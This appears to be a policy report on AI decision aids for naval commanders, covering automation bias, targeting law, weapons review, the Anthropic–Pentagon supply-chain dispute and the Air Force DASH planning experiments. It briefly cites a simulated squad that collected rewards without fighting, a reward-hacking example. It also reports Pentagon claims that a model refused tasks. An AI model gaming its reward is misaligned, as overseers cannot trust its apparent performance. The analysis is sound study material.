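The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that, after the inquiry, the Pentagon promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. The US Navy also began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) found that the existing displays did not serve even experienced officers well in simulated missions close to shore.

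Their list of common errors closely resembles what happened on Vincennes. Officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first judgement of a contact after new information had contradicted it. In 87 per cent of the exchanges they used to assess a situation, they compared events with patterns they already knew, and in 12 per cent they built a new explanation. Matching patterns is fast, but an officer who settles on the wrong pattern early may interpret later information to fit it.

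The researchers deliberately left the decisions to the officers and built a display that showed existing data more clearly. An arrow showed whether an aircraft was climbing, level or descending, and a side view replayed its height and distance over time. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment and the assumptions behind it. An officer treating a contact as a threat might see that the assessment assumed the contact was armed, and could send a friendly aircraft to check.

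Eight expert teams tested an earlier version of the display in a simulator. Each team worked through two scenarios with it and two without, in a varied order, so practice should not explain the differences in the results. With the display, the teams needed fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. Morrison and colleagues could not measure each part of the display separately, so it is unclear whether the altitude arrow or the evidence panel helped. The increase in defensive actions is also ambiguous, since a crew that fires more readily may also hit more airliners.

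The programme later turned to combining decision support with training. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes this as the programme's last line of research. Officers who have never practised changing their minds will get little help from a panel that shows contrary evidence.

### Patriot and the opposite error

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the losses partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in its equipment for telling friend from foe. The units' established practice was to rely on the automatic settings.

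The crew of the Vincennes misreported accurate data, and Patriot operators accepted a wrong result from their system, so a remedy for one error can make the other worse. An order to trust the system might have helped on the Vincennes, but only if it meant trusting the recorded altitude and not the F-14 label that an operator had entered. The same order would have been disastrous in a Patriot battery. Officers need to know whether each output was measured, inferred by the software, or typed in by a colleague.

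### Experiments on following and rejecting advice

Automation bias is accepting a machine's advice without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Horowitz and Kahn tested for both with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI then recommended an answer, and the participant could switch to it. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct.

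Participants who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among those with moderate knowledge and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. The differences are modest, and few participants were at the expert end of the scale. Only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

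Switching to the advised answer can be reasonable. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice. Officers on a warship need to be able to do the task unaided, because they can't usefully review a recommendation if they would only be guessing themselves.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They call the results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. These figures are for the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's answer:

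| | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of rounds where the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

After adjustment for age, sex, knowledge of AI, trust in it, and practice scores, cadets appear to have been less than half as likely as civilians to accept a wrong answer. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians).

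Military training may not be the cause of the gap. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in the practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. Adjusting for the practice score did not remove the gap, but that score is a rough measure of skill because it came from only five rounds.

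The bottom row of the table needs more caution, because its "rejections" appear to include rounds in which a participant had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues conclude from this row that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. About half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258, would have come with correct advice, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections. If the cadets were right at first as often as in practice, they disagreed with correct advice in only about 60 rounds, so most of the 229 cannot have been refusals of good advice. Until someone checks this inference from the published numbers, the 44 per cent should not be used to estimate how often officers will ignore a sound recommendation.

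More important for a navy, cadets responded to how the researchers described the adviser. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The description made little difference to civilians. Paying attention to test results is a good habit, but in this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. A supplier's unsupported claim of thorough testing could therefore influence a careful officer more than a careless one.

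### Do explanations help?

An explanation gives the officer something to check, but it can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, report that designs protect best against automation bias when they make people question a result and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

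No published experiment appears to show whether explanations help naval officers to reject wrong advice. To test this, researchers would have to record how officers respond to both right and wrong recommendations. Suppose officers accept 80 per cent of right recommendations and 30 per cent of wrong ones without an explanation, and these rates rise to 95 and 45 per cent with one. Both rates have risen by 15 points, so the officers trust the software more but are no better at telling when it is wrong, even though they would probably call the explanation helpful.

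The TADMUS evidence panel is a more promising model than a paragraph of reasons, because it also shows the evidence against the assessment. In the escort through the strait, the display could show that a boat is closing at 30 knots, that its radar matches a type common on fishing boats, and that nobody has seen a weapon. The officer could then ask the helicopter crew to look for one.

### Three hundred options

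The DASH planning experiments suggest that software can use up a task-force staff's time by producing more plans than the officers can read. If a program offers 300 options and an officer spends one minute on each, the review takes five hours. Six officers could split the work and finish in 50 minutes, but each would see only a sixth of the plans. One minute is also barely enough to read a summary, and too little to ask a captain whether the ship can carry out the plan.

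The usual solution is to have the software filter the plans. If it shows the officer only the ten highest-scoring plans out of 300, the review takes ten minutes, but the software has already rejected the other 290. Those rejections are hard to review because the officer never sees them. The West Point experiment could not measure this kind of error, in which a person fails to act because the software did not prompt them.

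The staff can check a random sample of the plans the filter rejected. Suppose 5 per cent of those plans deserved a closer look. An officer who reads 20 of them, which takes 20 minutes, has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 per cent deserved it, the chance falls to 18 per cent. Sampling can reveal a filter that is badly wrong but will often miss a single excellent plan. If the program also records why it removed each plan, the staff can spot problems such as one outdated caveat that has eliminated 80 plans.

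Whoever sets the filter makes a large part of the commander's decision. The supplier can reasonably decide how to detect duplicates, but the commander should set the minimum score, the number of plans shown and the weight given to safety. Limits from the rules of engagement or national caveats need a legal adviser's approval. The program should log who made each change and when. For example, a tired supervisor on the night watch might raise the threshold for small-boat alarms to stop a run of false ones. Unless the display shows the change, the next watch will assume that the lack of alarms means there is no small-boat threat.

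### Smaller staffs

If software does much of a staff's work, a navy may want fewer officers. War on the Rocks gives arguments for and against this. In the DASH test at Nellis Air Force Base, software produced plans in under a minute, while human planners took about 19 minutes. A small headquarters needs less equipment and gives off fewer radio signals, so it can move and hide more easily. It is also easier to fit on board a task-force commander's ship.

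A smaller staff also spends less time coordinating. If every section has to coordinate its work with every other, ten sections form 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2), and six form 15.

A smaller staff has less expertise and redundancy. Suppose a staff has five essential jobs, and each officer is unavailable 10 per cent of the time because of sleep, illness or a broken communications link. With one qualified officer per job, all five jobs are covered 59 per cent of the time. With two per job, the figure is 95 per cent. Software could cover some absences, but a network failure would cut the staff off from both the software and the remote experts when they needed a substitute.

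The article proposes cutting the posts that gather and format information, while keeping the experienced officers who coordinate and challenge it. It recommends that the Pentagon try this in one headquarters first. That is sensible, but a short trial would end before some of the damage appeared. Officers usually learn to question intelligence estimates by preparing them when they are junior. If a program takes over that work, today's experts can still catch its errors, but in ten years the navy may have nobody to replace them.

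Another article in War on the Rocks, about desk officers in the Pentagon, calls analysis the riskiest stage of their work to automate. It recommends that officers frame the problem themselves before they open the tool. A naval planner could write down the mission, the main threat and a rough first plan before looking at the software's options. This takes perhaps half an hour and gives the planner something to compare the options with. The article also suggests using AI to criticise a plan, which suits a small staff with nobody to spare for a red cell.

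### Fatigue and practising without the system

On a destroyer, the officer reviewing the advice may have slept badly for weeks. Babick writes that watchkeepers often work six hours on and six off. That allows less than six hours of unbroken sleep, because meals, maintenance and paperwork also take up time off. The medical experts who studied Vincennes listed fatigue among the likely causes of the false altitude reports.

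The aircraft-identification experiments cannot show how a tired crew would perform, because the cadets took a median of 12 minutes over the whole survey and were not woken during the night to do it. A navy could run the same kind of test in a simulator at the end of a watch, a few weeks into a deployment. If the officers accept many more wrong recommendations then, a level of automation that is safe when they are rested may be too high when they are tired.

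Users of reliable software also get little practice at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. To give officers this practice, instructors can insert wrong recommendations into simulator training and tell them afterwards which ones they missed.

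Tate and Cooke suggest that operators may need to take manual control in peacetime, both to keep their experience and to learn the automation's limits. Manual control slows routine work, so captains will be tempted to skip it unless the training programme requires it. Tate and Cooke also warn that ships may lose the manual fallback they have today, because future systems may be too complex to run by hand or the crew may be too small. Before a navy cuts the crew because the software works well, it should check whether those who remain can fight the ship without it.

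A full exercise would therefore include at least two failures. In one, the software stops, and the crew has to build the tactical picture and choose defences by hand. In the other, the software keeps running with a stale track or a false identity, and nobody tells the crew. The second is closer to what happened in the Patriot batteries, and it tests whether anyone looks at the track's altitude before the captain turns the firing key.

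## What law and policy reserve for people

A captain who fires a weapon on the advice of software has legal duties that he or she cannot delegate to it. In an armed conflict, someone has to decide whether the target is lawful, whether the attack would do excessive harm to civilians, and which precautions are possible. Command arrangements also reserve decisions for people. For example, only an authorised headquarters can change the rules of engagement, and only a government can lift a caveat it has placed on the use of its own forces. But law and policy do not settle how long an officer must examine a software recommendation, how much the officer must know about the program, or whether lawyers have to review the program before a navy uses it.

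### A commander's duties at sea

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, never on civilians or civilian ships. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the commander expects. The principle of precautions requires people who plan or order an attack to take feasible steps to limit that harm, including checking the target.

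*Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a report for the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies, bases these duties on Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The protocol's detailed rules on attacks apply at sea mainly when civilians on land could be harmed, as when a frigate fires a missile at a port. For fights between ships, it requires "all reasonable precautions" and leaves most of the rest to customary law. Lawyers and naval officers restated that law in the 1994 San Remo Manual, which many navies use, though it is not a treaty.

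In the escort through the strait, the duties divide the work roughly as follows.

| Duty | Question in the escort | What software can supply | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Is the approaching boat armed, or is it fishing? | A track, a likely identity and a confidence level | Whether the evidence is good enough to treat it as a military objective |
| Proportionality | Would sinking it endanger the fishing boats around it? | An estimate of the people nearby and the weapon's effects | Whether that harm would be excessive |
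| Precautions | Is there time to warn it or send a helicopter to look? | Time left and sensors available | Which steps are feasible |

The law gives no formula for deciding when civilian harm is "excessive" relative to military gain. If a weapon-assignment program includes a penalty for killing civilians, the size of that penalty sets how much military gain outweighs a civilian death. A commander who follows the program's ranking without knowing the penalty is accepting the designer's judgment of what is legally excessive.

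A plan can also change a ship's legal status. Under the San Remo Manual, an opponent may treat merchant ships as military objectives if they sail in convoy with enemy warships. In a war, escorting the three merchant ships could therefore remove their legal protection, and a program that scores only physical safety would leave this out of its score. If the boats are merely harassing traffic in peacetime, the law of armed conflict does not apply. The crew must then rely on self-defence and the rules of engagement, which may forbid a shot that would be lawful in war. The program needs information on which situation applies, which it cannot get from its sensors.

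### The reasonable commander

Courts judge a commander by what was reasonable to expect at the time, even if the attack turned out badly. After the Second World War, a tribunal at Nuremberg held that the German general Lothar Rendulic had not committed a crime by ordering widespread destruction, because he had acted on his judgement and the information he had. In 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out a fuller test in its judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. It considered whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

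This test protects honest mistakes, but "reasonable use" also implies a duty to check the available information. Information can be available to a commander who has not looked at it, as the airliner's altitude was on the consoles of USS Vincennes. By the same reasoning, a commander who relies on a program's summary may have to explain why nobody looked at the underlying evidence.

Trabucco and Larsen do not think that following a program's advice is unreasonable in itself. A person still authorises the attack, and human lawyers still advise on proportionality. But they argue that a commander has a duty to disregard a program whose output is unreliable, and to stop using it as soon as there is reasonable doubt, even if higher headquarters has ordered its use. Commanders cannot carry out this duty if they know only that a program is fast, so Trabucco and Larsen recommend telling them how developers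 trained and tested it and what its risks are.

They also expect better software to raise the standard commanders are held to. If courts and the public come to expect near certainty, some commanders may check so much that they act too late, while others may rely on the program too heavily. A commander who rejects a well-tested recommendation and hits the wrong ship may also find that decision harder to defend than before the program existed.

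Human review can become cursory when recommendations come quickly, as two Israeli systems used in Gaza show. Gospel, which proposes buildings and other fixed targets, can reportedly generate 200 targets in ten days, which would take 25 to 30 analysts about 200 days. Lavender proposes people as targets, and early press reports said staff spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Trabucco and Larsen judge that such a check is unlikely to serve the purpose of requiring human action.

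Twenty seconds may be most of the time a warship has to respond to a fast missile, and using it well could be all that the law requires. A 20-second review would be very hard to justify before attacking a boat that the staff has watched since morning. A fixed minimum review time would therefore be either impossible to meet in missile defence or far too short for a planned attack.

Their reason for setting aside the requirement that people be able to abort an attack does not apply to every ship. They argue that a decision aid takes no action itself and that people carry out the attack. But in a veto mode like Sycoiea's, the attack goes ahead unless the officer vetoes it, so the means of stopping it matters as much as it does for an autonomous weapon.

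### Does a decision aid need a weapons review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to determine whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty begins while a state is studying or developing the weapon. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. States disagree on whether software that only gives advice needs such a review.

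The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska argued for it in 2021, as Trabucco and Larsen describe. She proposed four criteria, and the table shows how they apply to a weapon adviser like Sycoiea and to a program that plans the escort.

| Criterion | Weapon adviser | Escort planner |
|---|---|---|
| Could it make compliance with the law harder? | Yes, by misidentifying a boat | Yes, by leaving out a protected area |
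| Is it integral to military decisions? | Yes, in a missile attack | Only if the staff depends on it |
| Does it recommend action as well as present data? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it meant to contribute to harm, directly or indirectly? | Yes | Only if the plans include attacks |

Klonowska's main point is that earlier programs matter as well as the last one before the launcher. One program may label a track, another may rank it and a third may propose a weapon. If lawyers review only the missile and its fire control, they miss mistakes that began in those earlier programs.

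Trabucco and Larsen reply that she overlooks procurement. A military already has to test and evaluate a decision aid before buying it, and it could add a legal review designed for software that is not a weapon. This approach is sensible for an escort planner, since calling every planning tool a weapon would stretch the term and require lawyers to review even fuel calculators.

The reply is weaker for software that recommends shots. Engineers can confirm that a program meets its specification without anyone asking whether the specification is lawful, so a program that ignores civilian harm when ranking targets would pass. Trabucco and Larsen also acknowledge that much of the procurement process is closed to the public and that some states have been changing their processes to keep pace with AI. A faster process may well drop the checks their reply depends on.

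Neither position fully deals with software updates. After a few six-monthly versions of the US Navy's Integrated Combat System, or one retraining of a classifier, the crew would be using software that a single review at purchase had not covered. A workable rule would require a new legal check whenever an update changes the data, the objective or the level of automation, but not for cosmetic changes such as a new colour scheme.

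### What NATO, US and UK rules require

NATO adopted its principles of responsible use with its first AI strategy in 2021. They cover lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability (people can switch the system off or disengage it) and the reduction of bias. They apply to AI generally, including AI advice, but they are political commitments and do not specify who must sign off on what.

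The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the 2012 text defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The 2023 version also sets requirements for semi-autonomous weapons, and it bans no particular system, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

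The directive therefore does not cover advice alone, because a program that proposes a route or a course of action neither selects nor engages a target. It can cover a threat ranking built into a weapon system as part of the weapon, because it classes a weapon as semi-autonomous when the software finds or prioritises targets and an operator chooses which to engage. Some weapons are exempt from the directive's extra senior-level approval, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks.

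The UK's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to AI across the Ministry of Defence, whether or not it is linked to a weapon. It puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reliability, and the reduction of bias and harm. It requires teams to assess a project's ethical risks and senior officers to oversee responsible use.

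| | NATO principles | Directive 3000.09 | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers pure advice | Yes | No, unless it is part of a weapon system | Yes |
| Role of people | Clear human responsibility | Appropriate human judgement over the use of force | Clear responsibility through the system's life |
| What users must understand | Results they can trace and have explained | The weapon's status and how to switch it on and off | Enough about the system for their own role |
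| Testing | Reliability within stated uses | Realistic tests of the weapon | Evidence that the system is dependable |
| Force | Political commitment | Binding inside the US department | Binding inside the UK ministry |

For planning software used by a multinational staff, JSP 936 is the most demanding of the three and the US directive requires almost nothing. A British officer and an American officer on that staff could have different duties when using the same program. None of the three sets a maximum error rate or a minimum time for review.

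The US directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it, in memorandum NSPM-11. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the deadline as 90 days, which ran out in early September, but no revised text appears to be public. Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a revision that would speed up fielding, compress testing or limit the judgement of commanders and operators. He noted that the 2023 text requires weapons to work as intended, stay within set geographical limits and allow people to terminate an engagement. Shorter testing would also affect advice if the program that ranks targets is part of the weapon.

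### Is slowness the greater risk?

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, set its current AI policy in three memoranda on 9 January 2026. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes them as an agenda for adopting AI at wartime speed. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who wrote in the AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what its designers and users want.

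The US Navy adopted the same judgement in its own seven-page strategy, announced on 14 July 2026. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, the strategy calls for warships to carry language models and AI agents that keep working when an opponent jams communications. Sailors would build their own applications on them. The navy would measure its progress by "Mean Time to Effect", the time from capturing new data to acting on it.

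The strategy also creates an AI War Council. DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) reports that the council is due by the end of December 2026 and will approve in advance any wartime changes to the rules on sharing data, classifying it and deploying AI. This would let people decide without the pressure of a crisis. But public accounts do not explain who would make the changes or reverse them afterwards.

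The first argument for adopting AI quickly comes from combat. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao wrote in the strategy's foreword that US naval forces had defeated hundreds of drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles from Iran and its proxies in 2026. An opponent who changes tactics every week can make last year's tested software useless. Waiting also leaves crews with their current methods, which failed on the Vincennes. China is seeking military AI too. The Decoder cites Georgetown University research on thousands of Chinese military procurement requests, which include AI for tracking ships and finding targets at sea.

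The time savings may be large. A navy program reportedly cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes, but that figure measures only speed, not the quality of the plan.

However, a software fault can reach every ship that installs the software, whereas one officer's bad habit usually stays on one ship. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that the speed and opacity of military AI leave more room for human error and miscalculation, though the technology creates no wholly new kind of vulnerability. Crews may also be unable to tell enemy interference from an ordinary failure. In one of the council's future scenarios, governments overestimate the short-term benefits of AI and race for advantages that do not exist.

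Moving faster also doesn't correct a program's wrong goal. The AGAMOTTO squad, which collected its rewards without fighting, is a clear example of imperfect alignment.

How the two risks compare depends heavily on the chance of war. Suppose fielding a missile-defence adviser a year early would prevent three hits on ships if war came that year. Suppose also that another year of testing would remove a fault that has a 40 per cent chance of causing an attack on a harmless vessel, in war or peace.

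| | Hits prevented by fielding early | Wrongful attacks added | Early fielding is better if a wrongful attack counts for less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of war | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 hits |
| War under way | 3 | 0.4 | 7.5 hits |

The strategy requires officials to handle risk as if the country were already at war, which means using the second row every time. That row was right for the crews who were shooting down Iranian missiles, but for a headquarters planning a peacetime escort, it overstates the harm of waiting. What the navy fields first also matters. A display that only shows information can go to sea early at little risk and collect the data needed for a test, while a mode that fires unless an officer objects warrants the extra year.

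### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier may also limit how a commander can use its software. The American company Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. In January 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use". Anthropic rejected the change to its terms.

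On 3 March 2026 Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two laws. Anthropic challenged both decisions, and two courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of risk covered | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
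| Result | For Anthropic; permanent injunction | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| On retaliation | The government had unlawfully punished the company for speaking publicly | The order followed from the refusal of a contract term |

The Pentagon mainly argued that the model might refuse to work during an operation and cause deaths. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence that the Pentagon offered. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The appeals court found the concern reasonable and held that the law did not require any bad motive, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

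Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points to weaknesses in that evidence. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's control over training and its theoretical ability to send updates.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling turned a law meant for hostile foreign suppliers against any government contractor (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel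 rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court does not appear to have decided on the request, so the exclusion upheld in September stands.

The courts have been deciding what the government may do to a supplier that insists on limits, but not who should set those limits. A military has a good reason to want that power, since it answers to elected leaders, unlike a company. A commander also cannot plan around a refusal that first appears in the middle of a fight. But the supplier may know best where its model fails, and "any lawful use" is a loose limit when the law on decision aids is unsettled and the department is rewriting its own directive. Excluding one company does not settle who should set the limits, because other suppliers may want them too. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, which then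 agreed to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, cites similar red lines and relies on contractual and technical safeguards.

Anthropic's two conditions, as reported, would not stop a model from drafting escort plans that officers then review. A mode that selects and fires at targets unless someone objects comes much closer to breaching the first condition. Navies could treat a supplier's limits much as they treat national caveats, listing them before the ship sails and testing whether the model refuses any task the crew will need. They should repeat those tests if a political dispute forces them to replace the model, because a different model will give different advice.

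### Who answers for one bad recommendation

In an invented case, the escort sails during an armed conflict. The task-group commander's adviser labels a boat hostile with 83 per cent confidence and recommends that frigate B sink it. The commander gives the order, the frigate fires, and the boat turns out to have been fishing.

The developer had tuned the classifier on a patrol where a fifth of the boats were hostile. In this strait 1 per cent are, so the true chance that the boat was hostile was 16 per cent, not the classifier's 83 per cent. The approving authority had tested only the previous version but let the update through. A staff officer passed on the 83 per cent figure without asking where it came from. The commander approved the shot after 20 seconds, although the boat was 20 minutes away and a helicopter was ready to take a look.

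| Who | Failure | What they answer to |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tuned the classifier to the wrong traffic and did not warn users | The contract, and possibly civil liability |
| Approving authority | Did not test the update | Department policy and its own superiors |
| Staff officer | Passed on a number without its basis | Military discipline |
| Commander | Did not use the time and the helicopter | The law of armed conflict, and military discipline |
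| Country that sent frigate B | Its ship sank a civilian boat | Other states, under international law |

The commander is in the weakest position, because an easy precaution was available and Trabucco and Larsen are clear that a commander cannot escape responsibility by pointing to the program. The order may not have been a crime, though, since a war-crimes conviction normally requires more than carelessness. If the boat had been 90 seconds away, with no helicopter ready, the same order might have been reasonable and nobody on the staff would be guilty of anything. Even then, the country could owe compensation if the attack broke its obligations, because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do.

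Duties are weaker for people who work further from the ship. A developer's mistake in an update could affect every vessel that installs it, yet the law of armed conflict is written mainly for the people who plan and carry out attacks. The Pentagon's software rules of September 2026 cover part of this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, they make developers fully accountable for code they write with AI, require a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and require a record of the models and main datasets used. Because these rules govern how teams write code, they would not necessarily catch a classifier that works as written but is suited to a different sea.

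B's captain also has a duty to refuse a plainly unlawful order. But the captain may have seen only a hostile label from the flagship, because the evidence behind it came from a country that had not released it to B's navy. An inquiry would face the same restriction. B's government would need the program's version, its settings and the data it used that morning, some of which may belong to another ally or to the supplier. The countries in a task force should therefore agree before it sails who keeps those records and who may read them after an accident.

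## How the outputs would be validated

The records needed for an accident inquiry can also help a navy judge its software before anything goes wrong. But they cover only the plan the commander chose. If frigate C searches ahead and all three merchant ships get through the strait, nobody learns whether they would also have got through with C beside them.

A course of action is harder to check than a classifier's label, which someone can eventually verify, for instance by boarding the boat. There is no single correct answer to compare it with, because several quite different plans may be sound, and its outcome depends partly on luck. Suppose one plan works 90 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent. If the task force could try each plan once, the two would have the same result 58 per cent of the time, and only the worse plan would succeed 6 per cent of the time.

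Assessors can instead list what any sound plan must get right, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did for mission analysis in MA-Bench. Planning experts fixed the requirements before testing began, so nobody could adjust the list to suit a model. Meeting a critical requirement earns nine points, a useful nuance earns two, and the most harmful kind of mistake loses nine. A brief can use any wording or layout. The score measures whether the brief covers what a competent staff would think of. It can't show whether the ships would arrive if they followed the plan, and the experts may have left something off the list.

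### The DASH experiments

The main public comparison between planning software and people comes from the US Air Force. In 2025 it held three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Companies and Air Force programmers had about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft during a fight.

In the first experiment, a US and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then through a similar one with it. The Air Force reported that the tools made decisions seven times faster and tripled the number of valid solutions, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Because the staff used the tools only in the second scenario, practice may explain some of the gain.

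In DASH 2, the task was to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was 400 times faster per option, though comparing the total times makes it 120 times faster. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the experiments, put the figure at 16 times. These figures may come from different tools or measure different things, and the published accounts don't reconcile them.

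In the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley says that the software produced 30 times more options than people working alone and was about as accurate. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem.

Claude was more cautious, saying that some of the options would not have worked and that the errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported an example in which the software proposed an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Both accounts can be right, since people make mistakes too. But the same error rate creates far more work when there are more options. Henley mentions one case in which 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid. At that rate, a staff would have to find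 about 90 bad options among 300, but only about one among three.

In that case, one change to the algorithm would have raised validity above 90 per cent. Developers who find a fix by studying their failures need to test it on new problems, because it may work only on the ones they studied.

DASH 3 moved on to full courses of action. Six companies and an Air Force team supplied tools, and the human planners came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. One problem was to protect a disabled, drifting navy vessel. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human plans. People typically took about 19 minutes, and the software took less than one.

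In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund gave several reasons for caution about the results. The company behind the 97 per cent tool had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and converted the narrative documents for its software. The organisers deliberately stressed the human planners, who had an hour to solve unfamiliar problems using unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Both sides received about 20 pages of background, and people forgot some of it under pressure. The human planners' 48 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how a trained naval staff would do on familiar problems with its own reference books.

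The weather also makes DASH 3 hard to compare with DASH 2. The simulation could not fully include it, so organisers had to announce effects such as a closed airfield themselves. The good result is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described, where a tool fails to account for cloud.

One operator, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave planners a starting point. This is consistent with the 97 per cent, because a plan can be workable and still need improvement. War on the Rocks warns that as models improve, persuasive explanations may hide weak assumptions better. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

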